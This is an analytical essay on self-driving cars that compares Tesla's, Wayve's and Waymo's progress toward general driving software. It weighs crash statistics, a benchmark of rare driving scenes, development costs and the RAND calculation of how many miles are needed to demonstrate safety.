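Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads, but the owner has to watch throughout, which makes it Level 2. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) puts active subscriptions at 1.48 million in June 2026. The Netherlands approved the software in April, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed. By July, customers in these countries had driven more than 31 million miles with it.

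This is good evidence that a learned driver can work at a basic level almost anywhere. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because owners catch the mistakes. An owner who has to take over once a week may think the software excellent, but a robotaxi that needed rescuing from danger once a week would be unusable. The Texas Tribune reports that federal investigators are looking into dozens of incidents in which Teslas using the supervised software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

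Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. It began offering rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, in "a few" vehicles, according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). By March the whole Austin service area had grown from 20 to about 245 square miles. But Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised 'Robotaxi' area in Austin* found only four to eight cars running without a monitor, and Tesla was still supervising those remotely.

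Tesla started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. On 3 September it added the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised far more, far sooner. The targets below come mainly from Electrek and CTV News' *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

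| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A million robotaxis by 2020 (set in 2019) | None |
| Mass production of robotaxis by 2024 (set in 2022) | Cybercab production began in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 500 cars in Austin and over 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of 2025 | About 42 and 130, almost all with monitors |
| Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas |
| Seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026 | Two on time and three in July, with Phoenix and Las Vegas still in preparation |
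| "Widespread" US service by the end of 2026 | Driverless cars in six cities in Texas and Florida as of early September |

The fleet has grown quickly since the summer, though its exact size is uncertain. The Texas Tribune put it at just over 200 driverless cars in early September. In October, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gave a rough estimate of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Hale (2026) counted 1,107 registrations by 29 November, but riders had logged only 518 of the cars. If Tesla puts all the registered cars into service, its fleet will approach the size Musk had promised for the end of 2025, about a year late.

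### Tesla's reported crashes

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the car and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles, so they had about one reported crash every 80,000 miles.

Many of these crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a pothole hit at 5 miles an hour and a Cybercab that another vehicle struck from behind. But one crash at 5 miles an hour sent somebody to hospital. In July, Tesla had claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 driverless miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable",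 since Tesla's driverless cars had been in about three reported crashes a month since May.

The driverless cars' crash rate seems to have fallen, judging by Motorhead's own monthly counts, although Motorhead argues that crashes are rising faster than mileage. Nine of the 24 crashes came before August, when the cars had covered perhaps 450,000 miles. The other 15 came in August and September, over about 1.5 million miles. That is a drop from one crash per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000, but with so few crashes it could be luck.

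Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car, which is more awkward for the idea of a general driver. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. Tesla's crash reports show that it sometimes needs remote drivers, but not how often or how well they usually drive. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in those reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report.

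### Wayve's tests in unfamiliar cities

Wayve has tested how well its model copes with new places. It first tried its British-trained model in the United States, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, before training it on any American driving. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the company then collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, and that with this data the model performed about as well as it had in Britain. This gives some support to the idea of a general driver, because 500 hours is very little for a new country. But the model had evidently performed worse without that data, so it still needed some local experience.

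Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a larger test that year, which took one model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it or using high-definition maps. The cars logged over 10,000 supervised hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's own fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities, but the company had a little data from carmakers or other partners for most of those. It had no earlier data for only 14% of the 90 cities, or about 13.

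Wayve's account doesn't include how often the supervising drivers took over, so a reader can't tell whether the model drove as well in those 13 cities as in London. The test was also small compared with the long tail. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they covered about 200,000 miles, less than half of what Waymo's fleet drove in a day in early 2026. Over that distance, they would have met only about 200 of the 10,000 kinds of odd situation in the earlier invented example.

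By February 2026 Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities without first training on them, according to *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve planned to run taxi trials that year and to offer supervised driving software in consumer cars from 2027.

Wayve's first public rides started in London on 3 September 2026, through the ride-hailing company Uber. Wayve (2026) calls this Britain's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, so the cars are not robotaxis in the usual sense. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial, which covers the city except its airports. Uber's head of product, Wendy Lee, told AFP that they would "start off small"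 (*Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, Hürriyet Daily News).

London is also one of the four places where Wayve's own fleet has collected training data. Launching there made business sense, but it provides almost no evidence of how the system would perform in a city absent from its training data.

### Rare scenes as a test of broad training

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how far training carries over to unusual situations. Its benchmark consists of a thousand scenes, recorded over two years, with features such as road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres an hour. Each model received camera images and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and had to plan a path. None of the models had been trained on these scenes.

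A path like the expert driver's earned up to 10 points, the same path at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignored the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road without a crash earned 1 and crashing earned 0. Paths in the top three groups lost a point or two if they were much jerkier or more winding than the reference.

| Model | Type | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end driving model | 3.29 |
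| DMAD | End-to-end driving model | 3.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose model | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose model | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose model | 4.18 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model that writes out its reasoning | 5.06 |

All three general-purpose models beat both conventional end-to-end models, despite having no driving-specific training. This is a striking result for broad training, but those two end-to-end models come from academic research and had far less data than Tesla's or Wayve's. The best score went to a model that combined driving data with written reasoning. Its average was only about halfway up the scale, and Wagner and colleagues describe generalisation to these scenes as still limited.

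The written reasoning also had little effect on the driving. Alpamayo 2 carried out everything it had written in only 14% of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path, the score barely changed, at 5.10. By contrast, EMMA, Waymo's research model, drove better when it wrote out its reasoning first. Eight of the ten reasoning models that Wagner and colleagues studied would have done better by following their written plans than by taking the paths they chose. These models seem to have useful general knowledge about rare scenes but often fail to use it when they drive.

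The benchmark includes no model from Tesla or Wayve, and the general-purpose models it tested are smaller and older than the best ones available by late 2026. Other traffic also doesn't react to the planned path. In one comparison, scores of this kind had a correlation of 0.59 with scores from a simulator in which traffic did react, so a higher score is useful evidence of better driving but far from proof.

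### The six shared cities

Robotaxis look like a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than an experimenter give comparable groups different treatments. Waymo uses detailed maps and three kinds of sensor, while Tesla uses cameras and no detailed map. Each company made predictions that others can check.

Before the Austin launch, Musk called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere" and expected "hyper-exponential" growth. If he was right, Tesla should need little work in each new city and should overtake a company that prepares each one separately. On Waymo's view, maps and extra sensors are worth their cost because they make a car reliable enough to drive alone, and each city will need some adjustment, though less over time.

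By September 2026 Tesla and Waymo both had driverless cars in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, which makes the comparison fairer because they faced the same streets and state laws. Waymo carried the public first in all of these cities except Tampa, where Tesla started in July and Waymo on 1 September. Tesla's zones in Houston and the three Florida cities were mostly outside the busy centres. CTV News reports that Reuters journalists who tried Tesla's service soon after it opened in Dallas and Houston had long waits and sometimes found no car available.

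Tesla's expansion looks faster than Waymo's when each is measured from the company's first driverless ride. Tesla reached six cities in six months, while Waymo took years to get from a Phoenix suburb to San Francisco. But Tesla started later, when chips and training methods were much better and regulators had years of experience with Waymo. Comparing the two over roughly the same period is more informative. Waymo added nine cities in the ten months to September 2026, and Tesla added five cities beyond Austin between January and September. Both rates are a little under one city a month, and Waymo was running about twenty times as many driverless cars as Tesla.

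Detailed mapping probably isn't what limits expansion. If it were, a company that skips it should be opening cities much faster. Tesla's executives gave other reasons in July. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said regulation differs from city to city. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, mentioned "kinks" in software and operations that the company wanted to sort out with a small fleet.

Tesla also prepares each city individually. Its investor update lists testing, permits and training for first responders. The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* describes cars in the Detroit area in November 2026 with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers. Waymo was already testing there with nobody in the front seats. A general driver may reduce the mapping Tesla needs, but so far Tesla has still had to test with human drivers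 first.

### Other explanations for the gap

None of this proves that Waymo's advantage comes from its map, because the companies differ in too many other ways, most obviously in their sensors. Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar, and one federal investigation concerns Tesla crashes in fog and sun glare. Sensors, rather than maps, might therefore explain the difference in performance. Wayve could help separate the two effects, because its *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* says the company's software needs no high-definition map and can work with different sets of sensors.

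The cars also differ in computing power. Tesla wants its software to run in cars it has already sold, some of which have old computers, so it distilled the driving behaviour of its newer system into a smaller version for those older computers. A robotaxi operator can buy a more powerful computer because the car earns money all day. If Tesla's software falls short, the model may be too small even though the idea of general learning is sound.

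The companies may also accept different levels of risk. Suppose two had identical software, but one would remove the monitors when it expected a crash every 50,000 miles, while the other would wait until it expected one every 500,000. The bolder company would open first, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that its software was better. Tesla's fleet stayed small for months, and Musk described growing as fast as possible "without harm to anyone". The slow start may therefore reflect caution as well as weak software.

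Outsiders cannot easily correct for this, because all three companies withhold important information. Tesla has kept parts of its federal crash reports from the public. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Waymo doesn't publish how often remote staff help its cars, and Wayve didn't publish the takeover rate from its 90-city test.

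The approaches have also become more alike. Tesla limits its driverless cars to geofenced areas, and Waymo's driver is now largely learned rather than built from hand-written rules. Waymo says its driver needs less adjustment with each new city, as one would expect if it were becoming more general. The remaining technical differences are mainly in maps, sensors and whether a separate layer checks the learned driver's path.

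### What would show that a driver is general

Comparing one company's results in familiar and unfamiliar cities would give better evidence, because the sensors, computers and attitude to risk would stay the same. Wayve could do this now by publishing takeovers per thousand miles for London and for the cities where it had no earlier data. Similar rates would be good evidence that its software's ordinary driving skills carry over to new cities, but they wouldn't show whether the car could handle rare situations without a human driver.

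The strongest result would be a safe driverless service in a city where the company had made no detailed map, collected no data and done no local testing. Staff could arrange permits and show firefighters how to disable the car, since those steps don't improve its driving. But the service would have to run without anyone watching each car remotely, and cover busy streets at night and in the rain. After a few million miles, its crash rate could be compared with the company's rate on similar streets in its home city.

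Tesla may provide such a test. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company promised on its October 2026 call that customers' own cars would drive without supervision in 2027. It skipped a question about upgrades for cars with older computers. If owners can sleep while the car drives through towns where Tesla has never tested, and the crash rate stays low, Musk will have been right about the general solution, though years late. If the software works only in places that Tesla has approved one by one, the cars will be geofenced rather than able to drive anywhere.

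## What driverless cars cost to develop

Mapping each city in detail and training a single system to drive on any road have both taken years and billions of dollars. The companies disclose some of this spending, but most figures for the cost of one car or of expanding to a new city are outsiders' estimates.

### Money raised and money lost

Waymo has raised $26.6 billion since the start of 2024. It raised $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026). Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced another $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and the company borrowed $5 billion in October. Waymo did not say how much of the February money came from its parent, Alphabet, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share at $13 billion.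 If that is right, outside investors supplied only about $3 billion, so the valuation is weaker evidence of their confidence than it looks.

These sums don't measure what the technology cost to develop. Some of the money will buy cars, and none of it covers 2009 to 2020, when Google and then Alphabet paid for the work without publishing a total.

Alphabet reports Waymo's losses only as part of Other Bets, a division that includes several other businesses. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, after losing $1.43 billion in the same quarter of 2025. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gives 6.5 million rides a quarter, so if the whole $2.05 billion loss were Waymo's, it would come to about $315 a ride. The real figure is probably lower, and much of the loss must come from research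 and new cities rather than from the rides.

The division's revenue is an even poorer guide. It rose only 8% in a year, although Waymo's rides increased from an average of about 290,000 a week in 2025 to more than 500,000 a week in September 2026. Either fares fell sharply or the division's other businesses shrank.

General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company, for $581 million in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Lincoln Daily News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous*, drawing on GM's shareholder reports, puts Cruise's operating losses over those years at more than $10 billion and its revenue at less than $500 million. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by stopping, according to Panday's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* (2024). GM said it stopped because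 of the time and money it would still need to expand in a crowded market, according to a statement quoted in Shepardson and Eckert's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022 after six years. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Argo never opened a sizable robotaxi business, so Ford's investment produced very little that it could sell.

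### The cost of a car and the people behind it

Published costs for Waymo's cars are estimates, partly from the bank Morgan Stanley. Sherwood News puts the older car at about $75,000 for the Jaguar plus $120,000 to $130,000 for the self-driving equipment. The new van, the Ojai, comes to about $125,000, including about $85,000 of equipment. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives a similar saving of roughly $75,000 a vehicle, with 42% fewer sensors, though the two outlets' savings figures may come from the same estimate.

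The equipment is fairly cheap per ride if each car gives enough rides. A car that gives 130 rides a week and lasts five years, which is a guess, would give 33,800 rides in total. The equipment would then cost about $2.50 a ride in the new van, compared with $3.70 in the Jaguar. If the van gave only half as many rides, its equipment would cost about $5 a ride.

Remote assistance costs even less. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 610,000 hours of work a year. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is about $18 million, or under a dollar a ride at the volume Waymo reported in February. In October 2025, Karpathy suggested that robotaxi companies had moved the driver out of sight more than they had removed him, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo has since disclosed staffing figures that rule out a strong version of his suggestion.

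The service also needs people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston in which replacing taxis with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. The model drew on observations of working services and 27 expert interviews, but its result is a scenario that depends on how many cars each worker can look after.

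The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* finds that robotaxi rides still cost passengers more than other ride-hailing in both the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed. Robotaxis should have room to be cheaper, because a driver can account for more than half of an ordinary taxi's cost. The higher fares don't show whether the rides lose money, since a company with more customers than cars can charge extra.

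Karpathy thought Waymo ran so few cars because they were uneconomical. A year later, DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company planned to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with borrowed money. At the estimated price, the additional 16,000 vans would cost $2 billion. Waymo presumably expects each van to earn back its cost, or it may be paying to establish itself in cities before its rivals do. Neither reason would mean that it had recovered its development costs.

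### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why it was so slow, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him on a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. He now thinks a demonstration needs only the first "nine", meaning 90% reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

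A simple cost model assumes that each tenfold cut in the failure rate costs the same amount. If a trip fails with probability 10^(−n), the system has *n* nines of reliability and has cost *n* times that amount. Going from 90% to 99.9999% reduces failures from one in ten trips to one in a million, which takes five more tenfold cuts. In this model, the first nine therefore accounts for a sixth of the total cost.

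| Trips without a failure | Share of the work done | Chance that ten demonstration rides all succeed | Failures a week at 500,000 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 35% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 33% | 90% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99% | 500 |
| 99.99% | 67% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 99.999% | 83% | 99.99% | 5 |
| 99.9999% | 100% | 99.999% | One every two weeks |

A driverless car that completes 90% of its rides without a failure will probably get through a single demonstration, and its makers can improve the odds by choosing the route. At 99.9%, ten rides in a row will almost certainly go well. People watching an ordinary demonstration couldn't tell that car from the finished product, although half the work remains and a fleet giving 500,000 rides a week would fail 500 times.

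Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace the other five nines would take roughly 8 to 13 years, so a perfect ride in 2014 would lead to a finished product between 2022 and 2027. That roughly matches Waymo's history, but Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained, and the answer depends on whether a harmless stop at the kerb counts as a failure.

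The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and it may hold only where the tools improve about as fast as the problem gets harder. In the invented example of 10,000 odd situations, all of them were equally rare, and the number a fleet had never met fell tenfold with every 23 million miles. In reality, some situations are rarer than others. Engineers meet the more common ones first, so each nine should need more driving than the last. But fleets also grow and simulators improve, and Waymo's cars now cover 23 million miles in under six weeks. If each nine took twice as much work as the last, the first would take under 2% of the total, and demonstrations would be even more misleading.

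A company can also buy a nine with people. Suppose the software completes 99% of trips alone and remote staff rescue nine in ten of the rest. The service reaches 99.9% for a wage bill in the tens of millions, when the same step in software might cost a billion or more. This works only if the car can stop and wait for an answer. Nobody in an office can help with a pedestrian the car is about to hit, so the software has to supply those nines itself. (Karpathy thinks production software needs similar reliability.)

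### When a narrow system pays for itself

Suppose a narrow system costs $10 billion to develop, about what Cruise lost, and can do part of a job that employs 50,000 people at $60,000 a year. The yearly wage bill is $3 billion. If the system saves 30% of that, or $900 million a year, it recovers its cost in about eleven years, ignoring interest.

Interest on borrowed money can make a driverless car project fail. Waymo's loan reportedly costs 5.25 percentage points more than a benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *Complement our equity financing with debt*). If the benchmark were 3.75%, the rate would be 9%, and interest on $10 billion would be $900 million a year. Savings of that size would cover the interest but repay none of the debt.

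Professional driving is a much larger occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers alone in 2024, with median pay of about $57,000 a year. Their wages total roughly $125 billion a year, and saving 30% of that would recover $10 billion in about three months.

| Workers | Yearly saving | Payback before interest | Payback at 5% | Payback at 9% |
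|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at $60,000 | $90 million | 111 years | Never | Never |
| 50,000 at $60,000 | $900 million | 11 years | 17 years | Never |
| 200,000 at $60,000 | $3.6 billion | 2.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.2 million at $57,000 | $38 billion | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

A forecast of three months is far too optimistic, because no developer would reach every truck at once and customers would want a share of the savings. If a tenth of the industry adopted the system and the developer kept half of what it saved, payback would take a little over five years before interest. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation expects human drivers to share the roads with robotaxis for some time, partly because automation has high fixed costs.

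An investor also has to allow for failure. If each attempt costs $10 billion and one in three succeeds, each success costs $30 billion on average. Automating truck driving could still repay that, but automating the 50,000-worker occupation would take 33 years to repay it, even without interest.

So a narrow system this expensive pays off only where very many people do much the same work. If two million workers are spread evenly over forty trades and each trade needs its own system, each system serves only 50,000 workers, as in the earlier example. The argument doesn't apply to narrow systems that are cheap to build. A system that cost $50 million could repay its makers in under three years from an occupation of only 1,000 people, at the same pay and the same 30% saving.

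### Spreading the cost over many occupations

A general model offers a way round this, because its developer can pay for it once and sell it to many trades. Suppose such a model costs $50 billion, and adapting it to each occupation costs a further *a* billion, where a separate narrow system would cost $10 billion. For *k* occupations the general model is cheaper if

50 + *ak* < 10*k*, or *k* > 50/(10 − *a*).

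The result then depends on *a*. Patel suggested to Karpathy that current models already have the perception and common sense that took so long to develop for driving, so taking AI into a new field might be like taking a self-driving car to a new city. The consultancy BCG estimates that opening in a new American city costs an operator $15 million to $30 million, and expects that to fall by about half over a decade. If new occupations were as cheap to add as new cities, the general model would be the cheaper option from the sixth occupation on.

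Karpathy doubted the comparison. He said language models still had many gaps, and he didn't think they generalised to new fields without further work. He was talking about the models of October 2025, which were much weaker than today's, but his objection doesn't depend on their particular weaknesses. A driverless car does the same job in a new city, whereas each new occupation has its own rare cases that someone has to pay to handle.

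The march of nines gives a rough way to estimate development costs. If six nines of reliability cost $10 billion, each costs about $1.7 billion. If general training supplies the first two nines in every occupation, it saves $3.3 billion in each, and the general model breaks even at 15 occupations, whether the jobs need three nines or six. The cost of adapting the model to a job depends on how many more nines the job needs. A job that needs six nines requires four more, at $6.7 billion, and an occupation of 50,000 workers would take more than seven years to repay that before interest. A job that needs three requires one more, at $1.7 billion, which an occupation of the same size would repay in under two years.

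The reply about separate tails is therefore strong for work like driving but much weaker for work that can tolerate one failure in a thousand. Waymo's research is consistent with this, since EMMA needed a great deal of driving data on top of its general training to beat a specialised model. Experiments with robots suggest that general training can make new tasks cheaper to add, which would lower *a* in physical work too.

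Patel raised another difference, and Karpathy agreed. Each additional robotaxi requires another vehicle, at perhaps $125,000, whereas another copy of a software agent needs only computing time. Once someone has paid to develop software that handles an occupation's rare cases, it can therefore spread through that occupation much faster than robotaxis can spread through a city.

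## Waymo's crash record and how safety can be shown statistically

A company whose cars have reached several nines of reliability still has to show that they have. This gets harder as the cars improve, because the worst failures become too rare to measure reliably. About one person dies on US roads for every 92 million miles driven, so a fleet could cover tens of millions of miles without a death and still be no safer than human drivers.

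### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show statistically whether it was safe.

The simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive so far that cars with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

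n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.00/r.

The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

If there is one death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The chance of at most one death is e^(−rn)(1 + rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 4.74. Two deaths raise the requirement to 578 million miles. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so failing that test would be weak evidence that a car is dangerous.

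Showing that a car is better than human drivers by some margin usually takes much longer. If its death rate is lower than the human rate *H* by a fraction *A*, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H).

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate would take over 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Accepting a 50% chance of detection cuts the figure for a 20% improvement to 5 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so detecting improvements in their rates takes far fewer miles.

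| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

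Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show a car was safe through test driving alone before releasing it. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in under two and a half days. A large safety improvement is also much easier to detect than a small one. If a car really cut deaths by 80%, it would have an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allowed up to two deaths. At four million miles a week, that test would take less than three years.

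The calculation also ignores everything people know about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, objects that nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The post favours asking how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than a human driver, and see a 10% chance that it is only as safe. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure that it is ten times safer. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 73%. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but somebody has to justify the initial 90% confidence.

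### Counting crashes the same way

Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) why these reports can't be compared directly with human crash records. Until the order was amended in 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they fail to report around half of all crashes and around a third of those with injuries. A raw comparison therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

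The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate reliable crash rates for them.

The federal data also needs a good deal of cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings from all companies to 2,450 distinct crashes on public roads. Towing can be a misleading sign of a crash's severity, because operators collect any automated car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of the 2,450 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually the one struck.

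Waymo leaves out trivial crashes by publishing separate figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, an airbag went off in any vehicle, or somebody was seriously injured or killed. It checks police reports for the last group. It counts all these crashes regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, and Waymo had to report the crash.

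To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives most weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense areas.

This largely answers the objection that robotaxis have easier roads, but time of day and weather also matter. The mileage data doesn't record time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Waymo's areas also lack snow, so the results provide little evidence about safety in snowy cities.

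### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the intervals assume that crashes are independent random events.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
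| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The count of three serious crashes is the least certain, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would reduce the improvement to 91%.

The intervals don't cover errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That figure is a national estimate, and the true one may differ between cities. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

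Robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure, but this can't account for most of Waymo's advantage. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the crashes used to compare severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But airbags go off whether or not there is a passenger, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

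The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most rear-end crashes, the driverless car is probably the one in front. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes across all companies from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. This difference would make the software look safer than it is if its cars helped cause collisions by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

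Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The RAND formula supports this, because even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show a fatality rate below the national one. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is the wrong benchmark for city streets.

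A single fatal crash can also be hard to interpret. On 7 August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include his death, although another car hit him first.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that happen now, but they can't reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

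### Tougher comparisons and outside analysts

The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo defends it as a measure of how its cars affect road safety today. Comparing its cars with sober, attentive drivers would require data on how many miles those drivers travel, which nobody records.

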